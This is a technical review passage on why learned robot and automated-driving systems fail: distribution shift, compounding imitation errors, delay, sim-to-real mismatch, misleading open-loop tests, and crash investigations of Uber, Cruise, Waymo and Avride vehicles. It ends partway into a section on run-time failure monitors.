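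Independent tests cover more conditions but control them less. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities chose their own scenes and tasks for the same type of robot arm. They compared policies in pairs 612 times without knowing which policy they were running, so no developer could favour its own policy by choosing the scene. The method ranks policies but cannot isolate how much a particular change in the environment harms performance.

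### Remedies and their limits

**Domain randomisation** varies the training scenes widely, usually in simulation. Paudel says the aim is for the real environment to be one of the variations the robot has already seen. The method needs no data from the place where the robot will work.

Fei and colleagues tried this approach with over 20,000 simulated demonstrations in varied scenes. The extra training raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent with a moved camera, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with a new starting pose. The training scenes came from the same automated system as the tests, so the result mainly shows that a policy can learn to handle variations its developers anticipated. Developers must still guess how widely to vary the scenes, and simulated physics may differ from real physics.

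**Domain adaptation** uses some data from the new environment. For a covariate shift, the simplest method gives each training example the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

Developers can weight training examples to match the conditions the robot will meet. If night images make up 10 per cent of the training data but 50 per cent of the images the robot will see, each night image counts five times. Weighting cannot make up for a complete lack of night images. It also cannot correct a concept shift, in which the relation between input and correct answer changes. To correct that shift, developers need new examples with correct answers.

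Another method, CORAL, trains a network so that its internal features have similar averages and spreads in every environment. Koh and colleagues tested CORAL and two other methods intended to make models robust to shift, and on most datasets none improved on standard training. This is only weak evidence against adaptation, because Koh and colleagues applied the methods only to the environments in the training data, without any data from the new ones.

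On the physical arm, two rounds of further training guided by estimates of success raised the carrot policy's successes under unfamiliar conditions from 8 to 17 out of 25 attempts. On a second task, successes under unfamiliar conditions rose from 9 to 16 out of 20. These gains are substantial for such small tests, but the arm still failed about a third of the carrot attempts.

The π0.5 experiments provide good evidence that **wider data collection** helps. The developers trained versions of the policy on mobile robot data from 3 to 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct samples the same, so any gain came from variety rather than volume. Performance in unseen mock homes generally improved with the number of locations. With 104 locations, the policy did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

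A policy trained on all 104 locations still did much worse without the data from other robots and other sources. Success improved more slowly with unfamiliar categories of object than with familiar ones. Variety helps only if it breaks misleading correlations in the data, as Xing and colleagues found with camera positions. Sinha and colleagues say that recordings from normal use may help little with extremely rare failures.

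## Errors that grow in the control loop

A working robot runs in a closed loop, where its movement changes what it senses next. By contrast, when a detector mislabels one image in a recording, the error doesn't affect the next image. Suppose a small robot has learned to follow corridors from demonstrations that all stay within 10 centimetres of the centre line. A slightly wrong steering command takes it 12 centimetres off. The view from there is a little unlike the training data, so the next command is likely to be worse, and soon the robot is 20 centimetres off, where the view is even less like the training data. This distribution shift comes from the robot's own error, not from faulty sensors or an unfamiliar corridor.

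### How one mistake can cost the rest of the run

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell published a limit on how much damage growing errors can do when a policy copies an expert. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. In the states the expert visits, the trained policy picks a different action with average probability $e$.

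Until its first mistake, the robot does exactly what the expert would do. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $e_t$, the policy's error rate at that step on the expert's states. After the mistake the robot may be somewhere the expert never went, and the error rate there is unknown. In the worst case, every step from $t$ to the end costs 1, which makes $T-t+1$ steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

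$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; eT^2$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 10. If each mistake affected only its own step, the total would be $eT$, or 0.1.

The extra cost cannot exceed $T$, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the bound as the smaller of $T$ and $eT^2$. At an error rate $e$ of 0.001, the bound stops being informative after 1,000 steps, or about 33 seconds for a robot that acts 30 times a second.

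The actual number of mistakes can come close to the bound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a case from outside robotics in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. With the same $e$ and $T$, the paper's formula gives about 4.7 mistakes on average. A robot that tends to drift back on course by itself would make far fewer.

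### Training on the robot's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. A policy trained on ordinary demonstrations controls the robot, and the expert labels each state the robot reaches with the action the expert would have taken. Developers add the labelled states to the dataset, retrain the policy and repeat. In the corridor, the data would soon include views from 20 centimetres off centre, each labelled with a steering command back towards the middle.

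With this method, the cost can grow in proportion to $T$. Let $e$ now be the error rate on the states that the policy itself reaches, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy controls the first $t$ steps and the expert controls the rest, giving the policy one more step raises the average cost by at most $u$ times the error rate at that step. Adding these increases over all $T$ steps gives an extra cost of at most $uTe$, which is 0.1 in the example if $u = 1$.

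The figures of 10 and 0.1 use the same error rate $e$, but a given policy may err much more often in the states it reaches itself than in those the expert reaches. DAgger's guarantee also requires a policy that can match the expert well across all the collected states, and a number of training rounds that grows roughly with $uT$. The simplest version of the guarantee assumes unlimited data in each round.

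Most importantly, mistakes must be recoverable. A robot in a wide corridor can steer back, so $u$ is small. A drone a few centimetres from a wall may crash after one wrong command. In that case $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left, which makes the bound quadratic again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert during training.

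Ross and colleagues showed that DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros. DAgger lets a half-trained policy make mistakes during training, which is harder to justify with a real vehicle.

### Slower and faster growth

More recently, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) have disputed how often the quadratic bound matters. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, they show that a policy can avoid quadratic growth by copying demonstrations alone if developers train it with the logarithmic loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the policy gave to the expert's action.

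The older analysis limits the average error per step. Foster and colleagues instead limit how far the policy's behaviour over a whole run can differ from the expert's. For $n$ demonstrations and a set of $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, the two approaches give extra costs of order

$$\frac{T^2\log|\Pi|}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{T\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

Under the newer result, a task twice as long needs twice as many demonstrations to keep the total extra cost the same, instead of four times as many. If the cost of the whole run has a fixed cap, such as a single penalty for failing, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the task's length. Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds for any given $e$, because the new result concerns how quickly more data reduces the errors.

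The linear result assumes that one of the candidate policies matches the expert exactly. This is a strong assumption, because a human demonstrator may notice things the robot's camera does not record. The result also requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, and a policy that shares what it learns across time steps. If a separate rule is learned for each step, the error grows quadratically again. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the policy and the expert did not widen on longer tasks.

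In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) object that such results depend on matching the expert's actions exactly. A policy can match a move in a board game exactly, but not a steering angle. If the expert steers 3.00 degrees and the policy steers 3.01, this counts as an error, so $e$ can be 1 even for an almost perfect driver.

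They measure the size of the error instead, and construct tasks in which it grows exponentially. If $\varepsilon$ is the error that a good learner can reach on the expert's states, its error when acting on its own for $T$ steps is at least of order $1.05^T\varepsilon$, up to a ceiling. The multiplier $1.05^T$ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. The 1.05 comes from the constructed tasks and was not measured on any robot.

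The result is surprising because the machines in these tasks are stable, meaning the effect of a disturbance dies away both with no control and under the expert's control. But the learner does not know how the machine responds, and two machines can produce demonstrations too similar to tell apart even when the right corrections for one destabilise the other.

The proof covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state alone and have either no randomness or a fixed amount. It does not cover policies that commit to several actions at once, and the exponential growth in error also disappears if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. If the machine may be unstable without control, as a two-legged robot is, no method that learns only from the expert's normal demonstrations can rule out exponential growth.

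These are results about worst cases and idealised learners, so none of them predicts how fast a particular robot will drift.

### Committing to several actions at once

Many newer policies output a sequence of actions, called a chunk, from one observation. The robot executes some or all of the chunk before it uses a new image. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this can stop errors from compounding. During a chunk, the policy can't react badly to its own small errors, so a stable robot has time to recover from them. With long enough chunks, the error during execution stays within a constant multiple of the training error, however long the task.

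This guarantee applies only if the robot executes the chunk, rather than predicting ten actions and using just the first. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks sharply raised the success rate. Robot arms often meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller already holds the hand near its commanded position.

For unstable machines, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions as the robot executes them in some of the demonstrations. The dataset still records the action the expert intended, so the policy gets examples of small deviations with correct responses. In clumsy demonstrations, the recorded action may be wrong. The method needs only one round of data collection, and on one simulated running robot it worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert.

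A robot reacts more slowly when its policy executes actions in long chunks. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026), a policy called ACT executed 100 actions per chunk. At the recordings' rate of 30 steps a second, it would go more than three seconds without a new image, long enough for a ball to roll away from where the arm is reaching.

### Acting on old information

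Delay can turn a good correction into a harmful one. Suppose a robot is 10 centimetres to the side of its path and at each step corrects half of the offset it measures. With fresh measurements, the offset shrinks to 5, 2.5 and then 1.25 centimetres. If every measurement is three steps old, the robot keeps correcting an offset it has already removed. It swings to 12.5 centimetres on the other side of the path, then to 15 centimetres on the original side, and the swings keep growing.

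Large policies can cause a delay of several steps. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports that its policy takes 80 milliseconds to compute a chunk on a high-end desktop graphics card, which is four steps for a robot that receives 50 commands a second. During that time, the robot can either stand idle or continue with the old chunk.

Continuing to move while the policy computes the next chunk of actions avoids the pause but creates a mismatch. As *VLASH* (2025) explains, the policy plans the new chunk for the moment of the last observation, but the robot executes it later, from a different position. Switching chunks can also demand a sudden change of direction, for example if the old chunk goes left around a post and the new one goes right. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) warns that the resulting acceleration can be far outside the training data.

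*VLASH* deals with the mismatch by adding up the actions still to be executed to estimate where the robot will be when the new chunk begins. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* feeds these actions to the policy so that the new chunk continues from them. Both methods account for the robot's movement, but neither supplies a newer image of anything else that moves.

*FASTER* (2026) argues that work on smooth transitions often overlooks reaction time. For example, a robot might take an image, compute for 80 milliseconds, and execute a chunk of 50 actions at 30 a second before taking the next image. If an object moves just after the robot takes an image, the robot needs about 1.83 seconds to respond, because it must finish the cycle and then compute again. Shorter chunks reduce this time, but chunks that are too short lose the stabilising effect. Zhang and colleagues calculate that fairly short chunks are enough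 for this effect and that extra length adds little.

### Differences between simulated and real dynamics

Motors add their own delay, which a simulator may leave out. A policy trained in simulation learns how large its corrections should be and when to make them. If the simulated friction, inertia or delay is wrong, those corrections will be the wrong size or badly timed at every step.

In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) estimated the inertia, damping, friction and position offset of each joint in legged robots at ETH Zurich, and a single delay for each whole robot. They hung each robot in the air, moved its legs back and forth at rising frequency, and recorded the joint positions. They then replayed the same commands in 4,096 simulated copies with different values for these quantities, and adjusted the values until the simulated movements matched the real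 ones.

The delay was 7.5 milliseconds on two four-legged robots, ANYmal and Tytan. A joint on ANYmal turns almost 4 degrees in that time at its top speed. The fitted inertia for one of Tytan's hip joints was 0.106 kg m², about four times the 0.025 the researchers expected from the motor and its firmware. Yet in an earlier bench test of a single hip motor, the fitted and calculated inertia of its moving parts agreed within 2 per cent. Accurate data on the parts was therefore not enough to predict how the assembled robot would respond. With policies trained using the fitted values, the real robots walked without further training.

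Those measurements were taken with the legs hanging free, so they don't cover contact with the ground. *Whole-Body Inverse Dynamics MPC for Legged Loco-Manipulation* (2025) describes a contact error on a four-legged robot that had an arm and ran a model-based controller instead of a trained policy. When a rear foot came down, the simulated joint stayed steady, but the real joint suddenly sped up, a sign that the foot had reached the ground later than expected. The controller's calculations also took up to 20 milliseconds on the real robot, compared with an average of 12.5 milliseconds in simulation.

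Each kind of mismatch changes a motor's response in a different way, which helps engineers find the cause. According to *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026), damping mainly changes how strongly a motor responds to slow commands, and inertia how strongly it responds to fast ones. Delay makes the response lag further behind as the commands get faster.

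Sometimes the only visible sign of such an error is a steady drift. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026), a two-legged robot drifted forward when told to walk sideways. Its tracking improved after the researchers used real joint data to correct the simulated motors and then trained the policy further.

Developers can instead randomise the simulated dynamics, as they randomise scenes. *Whole-Body Bilateral Teleoperation with Multi-Stage Object Parameter Estimation for Wheeled Humanoid Locomanipulation* (2025) says this often produces overcautious movement and takes a lot of tuning. Measurement also has limits, because ground friction and softness change with wear and moisture. Bjelonic and colleagues combined the two approaches by using measured values for the robot and random ones for ground friction and outside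 pushes.

### Why good scores on recordings can mislead

The easiest way to test a policy is to give it recorded observations and compare its actions with the demonstrator's. This is an open-loop test, because the policy's actions do not affect the next observation. It therefore cannot show whether the robot would recover from an error or drift further.

Cowling compared policies' errors on recorded demonstrations with their success on a real robot, a low-cost SO-101 arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. He trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations, measured their errors on 25 other demonstrations, and ran 930 attempts on the arm. The policy with the lowest error on the recordings, a version of Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

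In 96 per cent of attempts, the arm never left its rest position. The demonstrations began with a pause before the person moved, so the policy could learn that a resting arm stays at rest, much as some driving policies learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Testing the policy on the recordings could not reveal this problem, because holding still was correct during the pause and the demonstrator always moved eventually. When Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, although the error on recordings increased slightly.

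Two other policies had nearly equal errors on the recordings after 200 demonstrations, 4.98 for SmolVLA and 5.11 for π0.5, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts and π0.5 in 73 per cent. Counting only attempts in which the arm started to move, the rates were 71 and 73 per cent. The errors on the recordings were a fairly good measure of both policies' skill, but they did not reflect SmolVLA's failure to start.

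Within each kind of policy, those with lower error succeeded more often, but error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, error did not predict success. Four SmolVLA policies that differed only in their random starting point had errors within about 1 per cent of each other, yet they started the arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts.

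The study covers one task on one arm in one laboratory. Cowling scored Diffusion Policy on 24 future actions and ACT on 100. Errors grow with distance into the future, so the ranking across all the policies partly reflects how many actions were scored. The comparison between SmolVLA and π0.5 doesn't have this problem, because both used 50 actions. The room was also darker during the tests than during the demonstrations. In brighter light, the same Diffusion Policy models started the arm in 16 of 50 attempts instead of 2, so the change in lighting partly explains the failure.

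Scores on recorded driving predict closed-loop results better in some comparisons. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published results for eight driving methods on NAVSIM, which uses recorded data, and Bench2Drive, which runs a closed-loop simulation. The overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. NAVSIM's progress score correlated more strongly with closed-loop results (0.83) than its collision-avoidance score did (0.45). Very cautious methods did well on the recordings but lost points in the simulation for driving slowly or running out of time.

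Other driving tests found weaker links. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) reports correlations of 0.42 to 0.66 between skills tested on recorded scenes and closed-loop driving. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 saved versions of a driving model and found that those with better collision scores on recordings tended to do worse in closed-loop driving, possibly because recorded traffic does not react to the car, so a manoeuvre that other drivers would have made room for counts as a collision. Versions with better overall or progress scores on the same recordings tended to do better in closed-loop driving, so recorded tests could help or mislead a developer choosing between versions of one model, depending on the measure.

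The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends testing both on real recordings and in a closed loop with traffic that reacts to the vehicle. But the closed loop in the Bench2Drive benchmark is simulated, so a good score there does not rule out errors caused by real friction, contact and delay.

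## Wrong tracking, prediction and choice of action

A robot can detect an object early enough to avoid it and still hit it because of an error in tracking, prediction or the choice of action. The most detailed public evidence of such errors comes from crash investigations and recalls of automated road vehicles. This evidence does not show how often drones or robot arms fail in the same way.

### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

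On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test an automated driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

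The car had a roof lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, about 108 metres from the point of collision. The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
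|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
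| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a "goal" typical of its class. It discarded the past positions whenever the classification changed. A single position gives no velocity, so after most of these changes the software treated the woman as stationary. At a typical walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, a person moves nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, almost the width of two lanes on that road. Her positions taken together would have shown that she was crossing.

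When the classification briefly held steady, the goal assigned to her caused a different error. Vehicles and bicycles usually travel along their lane, so the software predicted that she would too. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and counted them as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. It assigned pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from a person's speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. This reliance on crosswalks appears to have been a design rule, not a shortcut learned from data.

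At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer right, around what it had classified as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible. Avoiding the pedestrian required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, which Uber's software defined as an emergency. The software then held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay, called "action suppression", because it was worried about violent braking for false alarms. Uber expected the operator to step in, but the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

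When the one-second delay ended, the software could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator had been looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

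The recorded speeds give a rough idea of what each error cost. If a car travels at speed $v$ and its braking rises at a rate $j$ to a maximum $a$, its stopping distance is

$$d = v\,t_r - \frac{j\,t_r^3}{6} + \frac{\left(v - \tfrac{1}{2}j\,t_r^2\right)^2}{2a}, \qquad t_r = \frac{a}{j}$$

Under Uber's braking limits, a car travelling at 19.9 metres a second needs about 42 metres to stop. When the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was nearly 50 metres from the point of collision. A correct prediction at that moment would have left just enough room to stop, with a few tenths of a second for computing and brake delay.

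At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had a little over 20 metres left. Police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take time to build up force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but much more slowly. Removing only the one-second delay would have helped less, because the software also limited how fast braking could increase. The car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph.

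The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. Such findings are meant to prevent recurrence, not to assign liability. It listed Uber's poor safety risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors. The NTSB also found that Uber had failed to manage the risk that its software would misclassify such a pedestrian and mispredict her path. In ISO 21448 terms, the software's limitation was a functional insufficiency, and a person walking a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk was the triggering condition.

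Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its new software would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. That claim is Uber's own and reflects many software changes together. Counterfactual simulation, which reruns an incident with one thing changed, could separate the effect of keeping the tracking history from the effects of the other changes.

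### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless robotaxi in the next lane, operated by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise (2024) published a redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, together with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, though it relied on data from Cruise.

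The robotaxi had detected the woman 38 seconds before it hit her and had correctly classified her as a pedestrian. It was also tracking the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for the two were consistent with a collision between them. But it checked only whether either of them would enter its own path. It did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit her and push her into the robotaxi's lane.

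The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and the robotaxi began to brake and steer 0.25 seconds before impact. It had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

Exponent concludes that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the first collision. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have been early enough. The software had about 2.1 seconds between the Nissan's impact and that point. Exponent is more convincing about human drivers, who typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and would then have needed more time to stop.

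The robotaxi's response after the collision depended on where its software located the impact. The collision detector looked up the object's last tracked position. By then the tracking had become intermittent, and the lidars used for this purpose could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a collision with the side of the car, although she was in front of it.

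A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. For a side impact, the software chose an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the position and the car drove on to find another.

The robotaxi reached 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. One of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car stopped 8.8 seconds after it first hit her, because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others and the software treated this as a malfunction.

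Cruise had designed the pull-over to move a car away from traffic after a problem. This is reasonable after a minor collision, but a car should stay still when someone may be under it. The software chose between moving and staying still using one uncertain estimate, the location of the impact. A rule that kept the car still whenever it could not locate a person it had just been tracking would not have depended on that estimate being correct.

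### What Cruise did not tell regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash. That morning, the company met with NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). According to Quinn Emanuel, staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". Connection problems probably kept the officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

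Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. About an hour later it filed its first written crash report, which left out the pull-over and the dragging even though NHTSA's rules require post-crash details. Cruise also left them out of the ten-day update, where it stated that there was nothing new. Both reports therefore covered the collision, which another driver's actions had led to, but not the robotaxi's separate failure afterwards. The 30-day report included the pull-over and the dragging.

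The DMV waited ten days for the full video. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise acknowledged that its failure to disclose the dragging was part of the reason. Koopman (2024) notes that Cruise later removed many of its leaders and cut its workforce by 24 per cent.

Quinn Emanuel blames poor leadership and mistakes in judgement, and says the evidence does not establish that anyone set out to mislead regulators. The firm interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but none of the regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The report's timeline, which rests largely on messages and file records, is stronger evidence than its conclusion about intent.

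### A flood detected and entered

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi detected floodwater and slowed down, but still drove into it. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio, that the flood swept the car away, and that no one was injured.

Waymo's recall report, which NHTSA published as 26E026, does not explain why the software slowed the car instead of stopping it. Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank. Slowing down limits the damage from a pothole or a shallow puddle, but it does not help much in water deep enough to carry a car away.

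A simple model shows how a planner can make this choice with good information. Let $p$ be the estimated probability that the water is too deep, $L$ the cost of entering deep water, $s$ the cost of crossing shallow water slowly, and $c$ the cost of stopping in a fast lane, where another car might hit the robot from behind. The planner should stop if

$$pL + (1-p)s > c$$

Suppose $p = 0.2$, $s = 0.1$ and $c = 1$. If the designers set $L$ at 3, driving on has an expected cost of 0.68, so the car drives on. If they set it at 100, the expected cost is about 20, so the car stops, even though the detection is the same. These numbers are invented, and the recall report does not describe how Waymo's planner weighs such risks.

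Waymo's safety board decided on a recall four days after the incident. The recall covers the 3,791 vehicles that had the affected software in their fifth- or sixth-generation driving systems, whether or not they had driven into water.

Waymo's interim limits on where and when its cars drive make them less likely to encounter a flood, but the recall report describes no change in how the cars respond to one. Waymo said it was working on "additional software safeguards", according to TTNews. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), notes that the company had not yet described a final remedy and requires it to file an amended report. Whether Waymo has since issued one is unconfirmed.

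### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's second recall of 2026, 26E035, concerns cars that drove into freeway construction zones. The version of the report that NHTSA dates 2 July includes six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. In these events, cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

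On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo's explanation is that the software failed to recognise the zone, gave priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The report does not name the other hazards. If a lorry stopped ahead, for example, a planner that treats cones only as objects to avoid hitting could steer between them into the empty closed lane.

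The earlier measures evidently did not prevent the Bay Area events. One possible reason is that planned closures can be added to a car's map in advance, while a car swerving away from something else has to weigh the cones in front of it correctly.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covers 3,871 vehicles, all with the fifth-generation system. Many of them are presumably also in the flood recall, so the two totals cannot be added. An acknowledgement from NHTSA (2026) shows that Waymo had no final remedy when it reported the defect on 12 June.

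Waymo began updating the software four days later, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated all its driverless vehicles by 29 June. To address both suspected causes, the update improves the recognition of construction zones and gives them higher priority relative to other hazards. It also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may already be in a construction zone, whichever error led it there. Waymo also expanded what its remote assistance staff can do when a car enters a zone.

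### Avride's unexplained crashes

On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Avride, a company that runs robotaxis on Uber's ride-hailing platform in Dallas. The opening document, *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), cites 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin and one alleged minor injury. It estimates the fleet at 200 vehicles but gives no mileage, so the crash rate is unknown.

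NHTSA reviewed a video of each Avride crash. Some cars changed lanes into other vehicles. Others failed to slow for traffic ahead or struck stationary objects that partly blocked their lane. In *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*, Jones describes one car that hit the door of a parked truck and another that merged into a van while avoiding a truck. All the cars had an operator in the driver's seat, but Jones found only one report of an operator trying to intervene.

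NHTSA says the crashes may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". That describes how the cars drove but does not explain why. A car that merges into a van may have failed to detect it, wrongly predicted that it would slow down, or predicted its movement correctly but accepted too small a gap. All three could look the same on video. The similarity of the crashes suggests a common weakness, but the agency has not yet identified one.

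### Calling every crash a perception failure

When a robot hits something in plain view, faulty perception may be only part of the failure. In Tempe, the software never recognised the woman as a pedestrian, and a steady, correct classification would probably have allowed it to predict that she was crossing. It might also have predicted this if it had kept her earlier positions each time the classification changed. If either change would have prevented the crash, choosing which failure to call "the" cause is mostly a decision about what to repair.

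Training the classifier on more images of people with bicycles might have prevented the Tempe crash, but the classification could change just as often for someone pulling a cart. Keeping the tracking history helps with any object that the software has trouble classifying.

In the Cruise crash, Exponent ruled out the unsteady classification as a contributor to the dragging, because the software responded to a collision with any non-vehicle as it would to a collision with a pedestrian. The wrong position, the map and the rule for pulling over all mattered, and a better pedestrian classifier would not have changed any of them.

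Perception is also to blame for some of these crashes. Waymo's cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs, and reordering the planner's priorities does not help when the software has missed a sign. Perception also mattered in the flood. In the model above, even with $L$ set too low at 3, the car would have stopped if its sensors had raised the estimated probability of deep water from 0.2 to 0.4. Better perception and more cautious planning can each compensate for weaknesses in the other stage. The same question of which stage to repair arises in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers cars that stopped for school buses and then set off too early.

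## Failure detectors and human fallback

Uber's test car in Tempe sounded an alert about 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian, far too late for the operator to prevent the crash. A run-time monitor has to detect trouble early enough for something else to take over, such as a fallback manoeuvre or a person. It also has to avoid raising so many false alarms that people ignore it or switch it off. These aims conflict because waiting for more evidence makes an alarm more reliable but delays it.

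### How a monitor detects trouble

The simplest monitors check the sensor data itself. Software can compare time stamps with a clock, count the points in a lidar scan, or measure what share of a camera's pixels are at their maximum value. Numbering the images would reveal when one is lost, as happened on Ingenuity's sixth flight. These checks take little computation and their alarms are easy to understand, but they find only the problems that engineers anticipated. For example, a lidar in fog can miss the car ahead and still return data in the normal format.

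Other monitors score how unfamiliar an input is. A perception network turns each image into a list of internal numbers, called features. Developers record the average $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each feature $f_j$ over the training images. During use, the monitor computes

$$D^2 = \sum_j \frac{(f_j-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}$$

and raises an alarm when the result is too high. Suppose two features both average 10, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.2. If a new image gives 11 for both, the first adds only 0.25 to the score and the second adds 25, because a value of 11 is ordinary for one feature and very unusual for the other. A fuller version, the Mahalanobis distance, also allows for features that rise and fall together.

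An unfamiliar input, such as a repainted wall behind a robot arm, can raise the score without affecting the task. The score can also stay low when an input does affect the task. For example, a network that has never learned to distinguish a pale tarpaulin from tarmac may give both nearly the same features.

A third method compares several models. Developers train five networks, for instance, from different random starting points and give them all the same image. If the networks estimate the distance to an obstacle as 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 metres, the estimate is probably sound, but if they give 12, 17, 20, 31 and 45 metres, the robot should not rely on the average. Running five networks takes about five times the computation of running one, and networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. For example, if all five learned to detect pedestrians by looking for a painted crossing,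 they will all miss a pedestrian who is away from one.

Monitors can also check whether two sensors agree. If they report distances $z_1$ and $z_2$ with assumed standard errors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the monitor computes

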